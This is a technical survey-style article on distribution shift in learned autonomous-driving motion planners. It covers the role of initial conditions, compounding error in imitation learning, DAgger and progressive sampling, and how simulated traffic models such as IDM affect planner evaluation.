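# Distribution shift in learned motion planners and the choice of initial conditions for training

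## What a learned motion planner is and what its training data contains

A motion planner is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that chooses where the machine will go over the next few seconds. In a conventional driving system, perception first turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of nearby objects, and prediction estimates how those objects will move. The planner then picks a path and a speed along it, and control converts these into steering, throttle and braking. A learned motion planner makes all or part of this choice with a function fitted to data. The older approach, still in use, is to write the planner's rules by hand.

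*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn every step from camera images to a driving decision. These systems often also receive a map, the vehicle's own speed and a route command. Other planners work from structured data. In PufferDrive, the simulator used in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), the planner receives seven numbers about its own vehicle, eight about each of the 31 nearest road users and seven about each of 128 stretches of road. It can return an acceleration and a steering command every tenth of a second. Many planners instead return a trajectory, such as a list of positions half a second apart over the next eight seconds.

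A learned planner's training data is finite and lacks some encounters that occur in real traffic. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*. Part of this shift comes from the *initial condition* of each training episode, which engineers control directly. The initial condition is the joint state of all road users (positions, speeds, headings, routes) when the episode starts. If every episode begins with the cars far apart, the planner may never practise an *interaction*, a situation in which one road user's best action depends on what another does.

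The unprotected left turn is a good example. Where traffic keeps right, the *ego vehicle* (the one the planner controls) must cross the path of an oncoming car without a green arrow to give it priority. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) catalogues 21 driving behaviours and gives this turn the highest safety load. The vehicle has to decide whether to take a gap in the oncoming traffic, keep clear of people on the crosswalk, respect right of way and stay stable through the turn.

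### Three ways of learning a planner

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, classifies learning methods by the feedback they use. In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates the task, and training reduces the difference between the machine's behaviour and the demonstration. For driving, the experts are mostly human drivers recorded by sensor-equipped cars. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a network to reproduce what the driver did in each recorded situation.

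The main advantage of recorded driving is quantity. The public nuPlan dataset holds 1,300 hours of driving, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo study, used 447,000 hours. But a recording contains only one choice per situation. At the same left turn, one driver waits, another creeps forward and a third goes. Guan and colleagues point out that a planner that must output a single path may average over these choices. Averaging waiting and going would leave the car stopped halfway across the oncoming lane. Newer planners avoid this by producing a probability distribution over several paths.

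Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of demonstrations. The planner drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties, and an algorithm adjusts its *policy*, the rule that maps each state to an action, to increase the reward. Distelzweig and colleagues train one of their policies with a simple reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. This training takes millions of interactions with the simulator, so the simulator's speed matters a great deal. PufferDrive runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan's simulator.

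The starting states have a formal role here. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, with cost in place of reward, as

J(π) = average of V(s₀) over starting states s₀ drawn from ρ

where V(s₀) is the total cost to expect when policy π starts from s₀, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. So ρ is part of the definition of a good planner. If one episode in ten thousand begins near a left turn, a planner that botches left turns loses almost nothing by this measure. States that the policy never reaches from any start drop out of the objective entirely.

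The remaining approach adds learning to *model predictive control* (MPC), an engineering method that can work without any. At each instant an optimiser takes the current state, uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over a short horizon, and searches for the cheapest sequence that respects the constraints. The vehicle carries out only the first action. Then the optimiser measures the new state and solves the problem again. In simplified form it minimises

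ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + V(xₙ)

where x₀ is the current state, u₀ to uₙ₋₁ are the planned actions, ℓ is the cost of each step and V is an estimate of everything that comes after step n. A longer horizon makes V less important but costs more computing time. With a horizon of two seconds, waiting at the left turn and edging forward may look equally cheap, because the difference between them shows up later. A *value function*, fitted to data beforehand, can supply the missing part.

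Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, built such a function for two cars at an intersection without signals. They drew joint starting states at random and computed an equilibrium from each one, meaning a pair of plans in which neither car could do better by changing only its own plan. They recorded how far the two cars together had advanced by the end, and trained a small neural network to predict that distance from the starting state and a label for the type of encounter, such as left turn against straight. During driving, the optimiser applies the network to the end state of each candidate plan and uses the negated prediction as a cost, so that more progress means less cost.

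In this method the training set is a list of starting states and their outcomes, so choosing the starting states amounts to choosing the data. The demonstration covers only two agents and one road layout at a time, and in the numerical examples an oracle supplied the forecasts of the other car's movement. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies the same combination to a physical industrial robot arm reaching past obstacles. A learned value function serves as the final term, and the optimiser enforces hard constraints even in states outside that function's training data. Pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning have no such safeguard unless engineers add one.

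### What an episode contains

To simulate an encounter, an engineer must supply a *scenario*, which consists of a map, an initial condition, a goal or route for the ego vehicle, and a rule for how everyone else moves. *SPHINX* (2026), a paper on safety testing, uses nearly the same list and adds the traffic controls. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) also includes a short history before the start, because a single instant does not show whether a car is braking. A *rollout* is one run of the simulation. Because policies and traffic can behave randomly, one scenario can produce many different rollouts.

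Much of this material comes from recordings. nuPlan takes its road maps, traffic and object positions from real drives and turns them into 15-second scenarios. The part that recordings cannot fully supply is the behaviour of the other road users, the *traffic agents*, once the ego vehicle does something that the recorded car did not. Four rules are common:

- **Log replay** moves every other agent along its recorded path, whatever the ego vehicle does.
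- **The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)** is a car-following formula that speeds a vehicle up towards a target speed and slows it down as it nears the vehicle ahead.
- **Self-play** puts copies of one policy in control of all the vehicles and trains them together.
- **Learned traffic models** imitate recorded road users and react, step by step, to the scene as it develops.

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) judge that log replay makes other drivers look far too aggressive, because they never give way, and that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) makes them too accommodating.

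### The probability of a rollout

These ingredients fit into one formula. Write sₜ for the joint state at step t, aₜ for the ego vehicle's action and bₜ for the actions of all the traffic agents. With the map and goals fixed, the probability of a rollout is

P(rollout) = ρ(s₀) × ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) × μ(bₜ | sₜ) × f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here ρ is the distribution of initial conditions, π the ego policy, μ the policies of the other agents and f the physical dynamics, which turn actions into the next state. The symbol ∏ multiplies the bracketed terms over all steps. If maps and goals also vary, ρ covers them too. Montali and colleagues required every entry to their challenge to separate π from μ, so that a traffic model could run against any planner.

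The probability of a rollout in use divided by its probability in training is a product of ratios, one per factor. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version with ratios for policy and dynamics, plus one for the starting state when the starting distributions differ. The starting-state ratio appears once, while the others appear at every step. A 15-second rollout at ten steps a second has 150 steps, so a discrepancy of 2% per step in the same direction grows to a factor of almost 20. The starting state still matters, because if training never draws a certain kind of start, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and no reweighting of the existing data can make up for the gap.

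In the left turn, the four factors can go wrong in very different ways. Suppose the ego vehicle needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane and the other car approaches at 12 metres per second.

In every training episode, the oncoming car starts at least 100 metres away, which leaves more than eight seconds, so going at once is always right. When the planner is deployed, the car is 50 metres away and arrives in about four seconds. The remedy is to vary the initial conditions and include many episodes in which the car starts about 60 metres away, where the right decision changes from going to waiting.

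The planner's own driving policy, or *ego policy*, can take it into states missing from its training data. For example, it may start in a familiar state but creep forward slightly more at each step than the recorded drivers did, until the front of the car is in the oncoming lane. No recorded driver was ever there, so the recordings don't show how to recover. The remedy is to train on states the planner itself reaches. Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as a source of shift, because ordinary learning produces it and nothing in the environment has changed, but driving researchers, including Hwang and colleagues, call the result *covariate shift*.

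Distribution shift can come from the traffic agents even when the start and the ego policy both match training. For example, the simulated driver may always have braked for a turning car, while the real one keeps going. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulated a left turn in which oncoming cars might either brake or keep going, and the ego vehicle had to work out which before committing. One comparison planner ended in deadlock and another waited needlessly. The remedy is more varied and more realistic traffic agents. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of the size of the effect. In nuPlan, an ego vehicle that followed the human driver's own recorded path scored 94 out of 100 when the other vehicles also followed their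 recordings, and 80 when IDM drove them.

The shift can be in the physical dynamics. For example, the road is wet, so the tyres slip and the turn takes six seconds. Engineers then need a better vehicle model, or training that varies grip and load.

*Strategic sampling* means drawing initial conditions by a rule that favours those from which the planner is expected to learn most. It directly changes only ρ. Kim and colleagues state that they sample the starting states and hold the rest of the game fixed. The choice of start still has indirect effects, because it changes the later states and so the trained policy. But if the simulated oncoming driver always brakes, ten thousand extra episodes with that car at exactly the critical distance will only train the planner more thoroughly to pull out in front of it.

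Wibowo and colleagues point out that robustness to one kind of shift does not establish robustness to another. When they tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simple grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component had changed. Their list also includes errors in what the agent observes and changes in the reward, which the formula above leaves out by assuming that the planner receives the true state.

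### Why low error on recorded data is weak evidence

A planner can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. In an *open-loop* test, the planner receives recorded situations and outputs a trajectory for each, and the test measures how far that trajectory is from what the human driver did. The planner's output has no effect on what comes next. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner drives the simulated car, so each action changes the next observation. An open-loop test therefore draws the states in the formula using the recorded driver's policy instead of π.

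Dauner and colleagues found that higher open-loop scores on nuPlan went with lower closed-loop scores. They trained a small network, PDM-Open, that received only the centreline of the route and the ego vehicle's recent motion, with no information about other road users. It scored 86 out of 100 in open loop, the best of the planners compared, but only 50 to 54 in closed loop. IDM, used as a planner, scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop. Lowering IDM's acceleration limit raised its open-loop score by ten points and cut its closed-loop score against reactive traffic from 77 to 54. In one of their example scenarios, PDM-Open follows the human's lane at first, then extrapolates its own small errors and leaves the road.

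Accumulated error is one cause of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results, and Guan and colleagues list others. An open-loop score penalises a safe choice that differs from the recorded one, such as waiting at the left turn when the human went. It also usually leaves out other agents' reactions. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that executes the plan, the simulator's physics and chance. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) concentrates on three failures that appear when a planner's trajectories are executed: stalling, moving towards a predicted conflict, and braking or accelerating abruptly. A planner can have all three failures even if its average distance from the human path is small.

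Later planners show much the same pattern. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven methods and found no significant rank correlation between open-loop distance error and closed-loop driving score (−0.36, p = 0.43). The method with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score built from collisions, staying on the road and progress predicted the driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. However, a very cautious planner ranked third on this open-loop score but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points. These samples are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

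The best evidence that open-loop error can predict closed-loop performance comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. The researchers trained one simple architecture at many sizes, and both open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell as training compute grew. They suggest that earlier comparisons mixed up differences in architecture, size and training objective. That is plausible, and it means that open-loop error can be a fair guide when a team is only enlarging an existing model. But their closed-loop test counted a run as a failure if the vehicle collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Because this test partly measures resemblance to the recording, it is likely to agree with open-loop error more often than a test that measures only safe arrival.

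## How a planner's own errors lead it into unfamiliar states

Covariate shift can grow from a very small error. Suppose a planner trained by behaviour cloning follows a straight lane at 12 metres per second and points the car half a degree too far to the right. This would barely affect its score on an open-loop test. On the road, however, the car drifts sideways by about 10 centimetres every second, so after four seconds it is about 40 centimetres off centre. If the drivers in the training data almost never strayed that far, the planner has few examples of how to steer there. Its next command is likely to be worse, moving the car to a position where the planner has even fewer examples. Researchers call this process *compounding error*.

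Errors do not always grow like this. Human drivers drift slightly and correct all the time, so recordings contain small recoveries, and a planner that has learned them will steer back from small displacements. Errors can keep growing once the planner is displaced further than any example in the data.

### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the standard bound on the damage. Let an episode have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the average probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Then

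J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Ten seconds of driving at ten steps per second gives T = 100. If the learner disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps, then ε = 0.001 and the extra term is T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10, where the maximum possible cost is 100.

The square arises because a longer episode allows more mistakes and gives each one more steps to affect. Over 100 steps, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average. In the worst case, all the mistakes fall on the first step, so one episode in ten incurs the maximum penalty at all 100 steps. The average total penalty is then 0.1 × 100 = 10 per episode. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the episode, it is about 5.

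DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, changes which states the training set contains. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. Training begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The engineers add these examples to the dataset, train again and repeat. Leaving out smaller terms, the guarantee is

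J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the same values as before, the extra term is 0.1.

Both figures are upper limits, and ε has a different meaning in each, so we cannot conclude that DAgger makes a planner a hundred times better. For DAgger, ε is the error on the states that the learner reaches, which are more varied, so 0.001 may be much harder to achieve. The value of u matters just as much. If the car has already pulled out in front of a lorry, no expert can undo the mistake, so u may be close to 100, which brings the extra term back to 10. DAgger also needs an expert who is available to label every state.

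Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the learner's extra cost need not grow quadratically with the episode length T. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, and the same policy acts at every step. Training that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations then reduces the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, at a rate that depends on the number of demonstrated episodes but not on their length. The extra cost grows only linearly with T if every step can add cost, and does not grow with T at all if an episode's total cost is capped at that of a single collision. Without further assumptions, even an interactive method such as DAgger cannot improve on this in the worst case. Driving meets these conditions imperfectly, since human drivers differ from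 one another and react to things that the planner's inputs leave out.

Steering and acceleration are also continuous, so a learner is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved a much more pessimistic result for this case. In some control problems, the execution error of any smooth, deterministic imitator exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, even when the expert is smooth and the system itself damps out disturbances. The result does not apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states, or if the imitator is more complex, for example one that commits to several actions at a time. Many driving planners do commit to a short trajectory, so theory alone does not settle how severe the problem will be for a particular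 planner.

### Same starting states, different distances to people

Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020), in *Social NCE*, ran an early experiment that helps separate compounding error from the choice of starting states. A simulated robot had to cross a space shared with five simulated pedestrians. The demonstrator was a trained navigation policy, and the imitator learned from 5,000 of its episodes. The researchers then recorded the robot's distance from the nearest pedestrian in each frame of 500 test episodes. The demonstrator almost never came within half a metre of anyone. The imitator did so clearly more often, and it collided in 11% of its test episodes. An imitator trained on only 2,000 demonstrations collided in 29%.

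The researchers kept the same demonstrations and starting states but added a loss that trained the network to distinguish the robot's true future position from invented positions right next to people. Collisions fell to 3.4%, and the robot's distances in the dangerous range almost matched the demonstrator's. Both imitators started from the same distribution of states, so the difference came from what they did after the start. When the researchers scattered the invented positions at random instead, collisions rose to 19%.

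The experiment is small and its simulated pedestrians follow simple rules, but it shows that starting a policy from the same states as the demonstrations does not keep it within the states they cover. The added loss gives the network information about bad positions but no examples of how to leave them.

### Using the controller's own states as new starting states

Progressive optimal path sampling provides such examples. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Initial Value Problem Enhanced Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* for problems where a numerical solver can compute the best path from any state but is too slow to run during operation, so a network has to learn the solver's answers in advance.

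The method first draws a set of initial states, uses a solver to compute the optimal path from each, and trains a network on these paths. The network then controls the system from the same initial states, but only up to a chosen time, roughly when it begins to stray. From each state the network reaches, the solver computes a new optimal path to the end. These new paths replace the later part of the training data, and a new network is trained on the result. In the next round, this network runs further before the solver takes over.

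Every state at which the solver takes over is an initial condition, because an optimal path starts there. The controller's own behaviour, rather than an engineer's choice, determines the distribution of these states. The training data therefore includes the displacements that this controller really produces, each with an optimal path for recovering from it.

Zhang and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional control problem in which the solver's answers contain errors with mean δm and variance δ²σ². With ordinary sampling, the expected extra cost over an episode of length T is (T² + 1)(m² + σ²/NT)δ², where NT is the number of solved paths. With progressive sampling and the same number of solver calls, it is at most 3(m² + σ²/N)δ². If the error is purely systematic (σ = 0) and T = 100, the extra cost is more than 3,000 times as large under ordinary sampling as under progressive sampling. The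 extra cost also grows quadratically with T after a single round of DAgger.

Their main experiment was a simulated drone landing with 12 state variables. A network trained on 500 optimal paths had an average cost of 16.4 times the optimum, even with each test capped at 20 times. After one round of progressive sampling the ratio was 3.7, and after two it was 1.17. The researchers also compared ways of spending the same budget of 1,500 solved paths:

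| How the training paths were chosen | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| Random starting states | 2.15 |
| Starting states where the current controller's cost is high | 1.94 |
| Starting states that need strong control actions | 1.75 |
| Starting states where the controller's cost is furthest from the optimum | 1.45 |
| States that the controller reaches in flight | 1.17 |

Three of these rules favour difficult states at the start of the flight. All three beat random choice but did worse than sampling from the middle of the controller's own flights. However, tripling the number of random paths had already cut the ratio from 16.4 to 2.15, so most of the improvement on this task came from adding more paths.

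On a second task, in which a seven-jointed robot arm reaches for a target, adding more ordinary training paths hardly helped. The average ratio, with each test capped at 2, was 1.92 after training on 300 paths and 1.89 after 900. Progressive sampling lowered it to between 1.07 and 1.15. The extra ordinary paths came from the same starting distribution, so they mostly repeated the expert's states and included few of the states the network reaches through its own errors.

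DAgger did about as well as progressive sampling in the easier tests. In the landing task it scored 1.07 against 1.09 for progressive sampling, but with 300 initial paths instead of 500 it did worse, at 1.41 against 1.29. On a longer arm movement, progressive sampling averaged 1.36 and DAgger 1.63 or 1.85, depending on when it collected states. Another round of DAgger made the result worse. The likely reason is that DAgger runs an early, poor controller almost to the end and then trains on the late states it reaches, which a better controller would never enter.

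None of these tasks includes another agent, and the solver has an exact model of the system. In traffic, the solver would also need a model of how other drivers react.

### Finding correct actions for the new states

A driving team that wants to train a planner on the states it reaches itself needs correct actions for states that no recorded driver has been in. Asking human drivers to label each state is slow and expensive. Recent work instead gets the actions from an optimiser, a set of rules or the original recording.

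In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer a model car around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second, with model predictive control as the expert. The predictive controller labelled the states that the network reached. DAgger would otherwise put a half-trained policy in control of a physical vehicle, so the researchers let only certified networks drive.

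The certificate is a mathematical test of the network together with a simplified model of the car. The network passes if the test finds a measure of distance from the desired path that must shrink at every step, in which case the modelled car always returns to the path. When a newly trained network fails, the algorithm searches for nearby parameters that pass, and if it finds none, it keeps the previous network. As a further precaution, the optimiser could take over the steering during data collection.

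DAgger reduced the typical sideways error for all three kinds of training that Vu and colleagues tried. The error fell from 5.7 to 4.7 centimetres for plain behaviour cloning, from 5.6 to 3.9 for a policy trained on the long-term cost of each steering action, and from 4.3 to 3.9 for a policy trained on both objectives with the certificate. The optimiser's own error was 4.2. The policy that copied the optimiser's steering most closely was not the one that tracked the path best. Heading error rose slightly in two of the three cases. The value of the certificate is hard to judge from this experiment, because all six networks passed the test, including the plain behaviour-cloning one. The guarantee covers steering along a path in the simplified model and does not account for other road users.

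*Learning from Mistakes* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) uses rules instead of an expert to judge a planner's trajectories. The planner generates several candidate trajectories and picks one. After ordinary imitation training, the researchers ran it in log replay and saved the states from every run that ended in failure, whereas other methods restart training episodes from states shortly before a failure. For each saved state, a program checks which candidates are valid, for example whether they avoid hitting anyone in the recorded future. Further training raises the total probability of the valid candidates without specifying which of them a human would choose. The planner keeps training on human driving at the same time so that it does not forget what it learned by imitation.

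On recordings of four intersections, training that included states from failed runs cut the share of runs with a collision from 38% to 10% and raised the success rate from 58.5% to 87%. The same kind of training on the original recordings alone left collisions at 36%, so most of the reduction came from including the states from failed runs. When the only rule in training was to avoid collisions, the planner learned to stop in a safe spot and wait for the simulation to end, and 25% of runs still had a collision. Adding a rule against getting stuck lowered that to 10%.

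On nuPlan, the planner's overall score rose from 0.37 to 0.67, still below the 0.70 of the rule-based IDM planner. Although the planner drove better, its imitation loss, which measures disagreement with the recorded human driver, rose sharply when training on mistakes began.

The path that the human drove in the recording can also serve as the training target. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained networks to predict the ego vehicle's motion over the next six seconds. In their closed-loop training, the simulated car follows the start of the prediction, which takes it slightly off the recorded path. The network then predicts again from this new state with the recorded path still as the target, so it learns to steer back.

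The comparison is informative because the closed-loop and open-loop versions used the same architecture and the same recorded scenes. When the car carried out one six-second prediction without replanning, both versions collided in 3.0% of cases on the nuScenes dataset. When it replanned every half second, so that the network had to work from the results of its own earlier predictions, the open-loop version collided in 4.0% of cases and the closed-loop version in 3.1%. The open-loop version left the road in 5.7% of cases and the closed-loop version in 1.9%. The collision rates were identical for the first second and a half and then diverged, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

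The effect was larger in DeepScenario, a set of dense intersection scenes, where collisions fell from 4.5% to 2.9% and off-road driving from 22% to 9%. In Argoverse 2, collisions fell only from 2.8% to 2.4% and off-road driving from 17% to 15%. Yadav and colleagues suspect that Argoverse 2's finer time resolution keeps even the open-loop version from drifting far.

The paper's title refers to whether the error of a later prediction can change an earlier one during training. If it can, the car ends up in a state from which prediction is easier. The researchers block this because they want the network to recover from the state it is in instead of avoiding that state. Without the block, each network had its lowest collision rate at the replanning interval used in its training. With the block, networks trained at long intervals also worked well at short ones.

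When a car has drifted far from a recorded path, that path may be a poor target, and forcing the car back to it could cause jerky driving. The researchers tested for this and found fewer violations of the jerk limit than in the open-loop version. But the surrounding traffic only replayed recorded motion, so the network could not learn how other drivers would respond to its drifting.

### Displaced starts and self-play

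Engineers can also put the car into unfamiliar states on purpose. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) shifted the recorded car sideways or turned it slightly, then computed a smooth path back as the training target. This changes the distribution of initial conditions directly, without running the planner, but the engineer has to guess which errors the planner will make. Arasteh and colleagues warn that the shifts may not resemble the planner's real errors and can teach it to swerve. Yadav and colleagues add that some shifted states may be physically impossible for a car to reach.

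*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) compares adding recovery data with training on the planner's own states. It uses three versions of DrivoR, a network that plans from camera images. The first learned from human recordings. The second also learned from recovery examples in SimScale, a synthetic dataset that places the ego vehicle away from its recorded path. The third learned through what the paper calls self-play DAgger, with no human trajectories as targets.

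In self-play DAgger, a small teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning from structured data about the road and other vehicles. The image-based student then drives all the vehicles in a simplified simulator. At each state the student reaches, the program copies the simulation and lets the teacher drive from there, and the teacher's path becomes the student's target. The researchers then adapt only the image-processing part of the network to real camera images. Training the teacher takes a lot of computation (25 billion steps), but the teacher can label any state the student reaches.

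The results come from two benchmarks. NAVSIM-v2 scores planned trajectories, and its second stage starts the ego vehicle from displaced positions. HUGSIM runs the planner in closed loop in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes. Higher scores are better in each column.

| Training of DrivoR | NAVSIM-v2, overall | NAVSIM-v2, displaced starts | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 48.3 | 59.4 | 35.7 |
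| Human recordings and SimScale recoveries | 54.7 | 64.6 | 38.1 |
| Self-play DAgger | 50.1 | 63.5 | 38.5 |

Recovery data and self-play DAgger gave similar gains from displaced starts and in closed loop. SimScale clearly leads in the overall NAVSIM-v2 score, partly because it selected trajectories that score well on that benchmark.

Rowe and colleagues trained a simpler version of DrivoR in their simulator in three ways and tested each result in HUGSIM. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning vehicle scored 30.1, and self-play DAgger scored 33.2. Most of the improvement came with the switch to training on states that the planner had reached itself. Letting the planner drive the other vehicles too added about three points, some of which may be due to the larger amount of data, because every vehicle in a scene then supplies training examples.

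Rowe and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that starts close to the edge of the road and must turn slowly and carefully to stay on it. The self-play planner slows down and steers back towards its lane, while the imitation-trained planner steers too little and drifts off the road. This is a single hand-picked case, but the scores from displaced starts are consistent with it. The researchers say that cars are often near the road edge during self-play, while human recordings rarely contain such positions.

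Training the planner on its own states did not help in every scene. In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the imitation-trained planner, which learned from human recordings, scored 32.5 and the self-play planner scored 21.6. The imitation-trained planner tended to drive fast and so escaped the other vehicles, while the self-play planner gave way to them and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the imitation-trained planner collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the self-play planner at 2.0.

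## What happens when other road users behave unlike the simulated traffic

The self-play planner that got stuck in HUGSIM's hardest scenes had trained among copies of itself, which lose reward when they crash, so it had little practice with drivers who refuse to make room. Any planner that learns by interacting with simulated traffic has some version of this problem, because training favours whatever works against the simulated drivers.

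Suppose the planner in the left-turn example earns one point for turning at once safely and half a point for waiting, and loses 20 points in a crash. If the oncoming car brakes with probability p and otherwise hits the ego vehicle, turning at once earns p − 20(1 − p) points on average, which is better than waiting only when p is above 0.976. In a simulator where the oncoming car always brakes, the planner learns to turn at once. If only four in five real drivers brake, the same policy loses an average of 3.2 points per turn.

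The planner may also fail to learn which cues to watch for. When every simulated driver eventually gives way, the reward does not depend on whether the oncoming car has begun to slow down. Training then does not teach the network to use that information, even though its inputs contain it.

Self-play replaces the fixed simulated driver with copies of the planner, so the traffic improves as the planner does. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on another self-play simulator, describes this as an automatic curriculum, since more competent traffic creates harder interactions without manual design. But the copies share the same driving habits. If they all let the car nearer the intersection go first, each can safely rely on the others to do so, and a human driver with a different habit puts them in a situation that is new to all of them.

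### What IDM cars cannot do

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model in 2000 as a model of congested traffic. It sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would like to reach, a its maximum acceleration and s the gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ, usually 4, controls how early the acceleration tails off as the car nears its target speed. The remaining term, s*, is the gap the model aims for:

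s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here s₀ is the smallest gap at a standstill, T the following time, Δv the speed at which the car is approaching the one ahead, and b a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the gap shrinks below s*, that term grows quickly and the car brakes.

The IDM formula includes only one other vehicle, the one directly ahead. Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 12 metres per second with v₀ = 15, a = 1.5, s₀ = 1 and T = 1.5, and a car in the next lane at the same speed signals to move over. The IDM car has no vehicle ahead, so it accelerates at 0.9 metres per second squared and does nothing to open a gap. If the other car moves over and leaves 8 metres between them, s* is 19 metres and the formula gives a braking rate of 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. A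 human driver would probably have eased off or closed the gap some seconds earlier.

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) report in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM cars in nuPlan ignore attempts to change lane and then brake too hard. They warn that a planner can take advantage of such passive traffic by driving aggressively. The IDM cars also keep to the centre of their lane, so the planner never encounters one that overtakes, cuts in or stops at the roadside.

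### Replacing IDM with learned traffic in nuPlan

To measure how much this matters, Hagedorn and colleagues replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with SMART, a learned traffic model. SMART works much like a language model, but its vocabulary consists of 1,024 half-second pieces of motion. Given the map and the last second of everyone's movement, it predicts which piece each road user will carry out next. The researchers trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. In the tests, it made new predictions from the current scene every half second and always used the most probable piece.

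SMART cars move much more like the recorded cars than IDM cars do. Over eight seconds, they averaged 0.75 metres from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. SMART cars also change lanes, make U-turns and react to vehicles beside them.

The team then ran 13 existing planners, without retraining them, and the recorded human path in the same scenes with each kind of traffic. The planners included PDM-Closed (PDM for short), a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, and CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in nuPlan's own simulator with IDM traffic. PDM cannot change lanes and assumes that everyone else will hold their current velocity for four seconds. It generates 15 candidate trajectories with the IDM formula at different target speeds, scores them for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one.

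The table gives the scores of seven planners, first with IDM traffic and then with SMART traffic. The standard set, Val14, has 1,090 scenes. The hard set has 280, chosen because PDM scored badly on them. The last column covers ten lane changes in dense traffic, taken from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to recorded scenes.

| Planner | Standard scenes | Hard scenes | Dense lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
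| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 | 62 → 46 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 87 → 84 | 76 → 69 | 48 → 37 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 | 16 → 27 |
| GameFormer (imitation and rules) | 82 → 78 | 70 → 62 | 28 → 37 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 | 74 → 42 |
| IDM, used as a planner (rules) | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 | 63 → 53 |

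On the standard scenes, most planners lost between two and five points, and their order hardly changed. CaRL, which had tied with PDM, now led it by one point. Planners trained purely by imitation lost 5.2 points on average, and rule-based planners lost 2.0. On the hard scenes, rule-based planners lost more, an average of 4.5 points compared with 2.8 for the imitation planners. PlanTF, which had scored below the IDM planner on these scenes, overtook it.

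Switching from IDM to SMART traffic changed the ranking of all 13 planners much more in the dense lane changes. PlanTF came first with IDM traffic, and the simple IDM planner came first with SMART traffic. Two imitation planners fell from 61 points to zero. CaRL lost 37 points, which Hagedorn and colleagues attribute to its training among IDM cars. That explanation fits, but there were only ten scenes, and many of them had no safe gap to move into once the traffic behaved realistically. With SMART traffic, CaRL had improved by 6 points in light traffic and 11 in medium.

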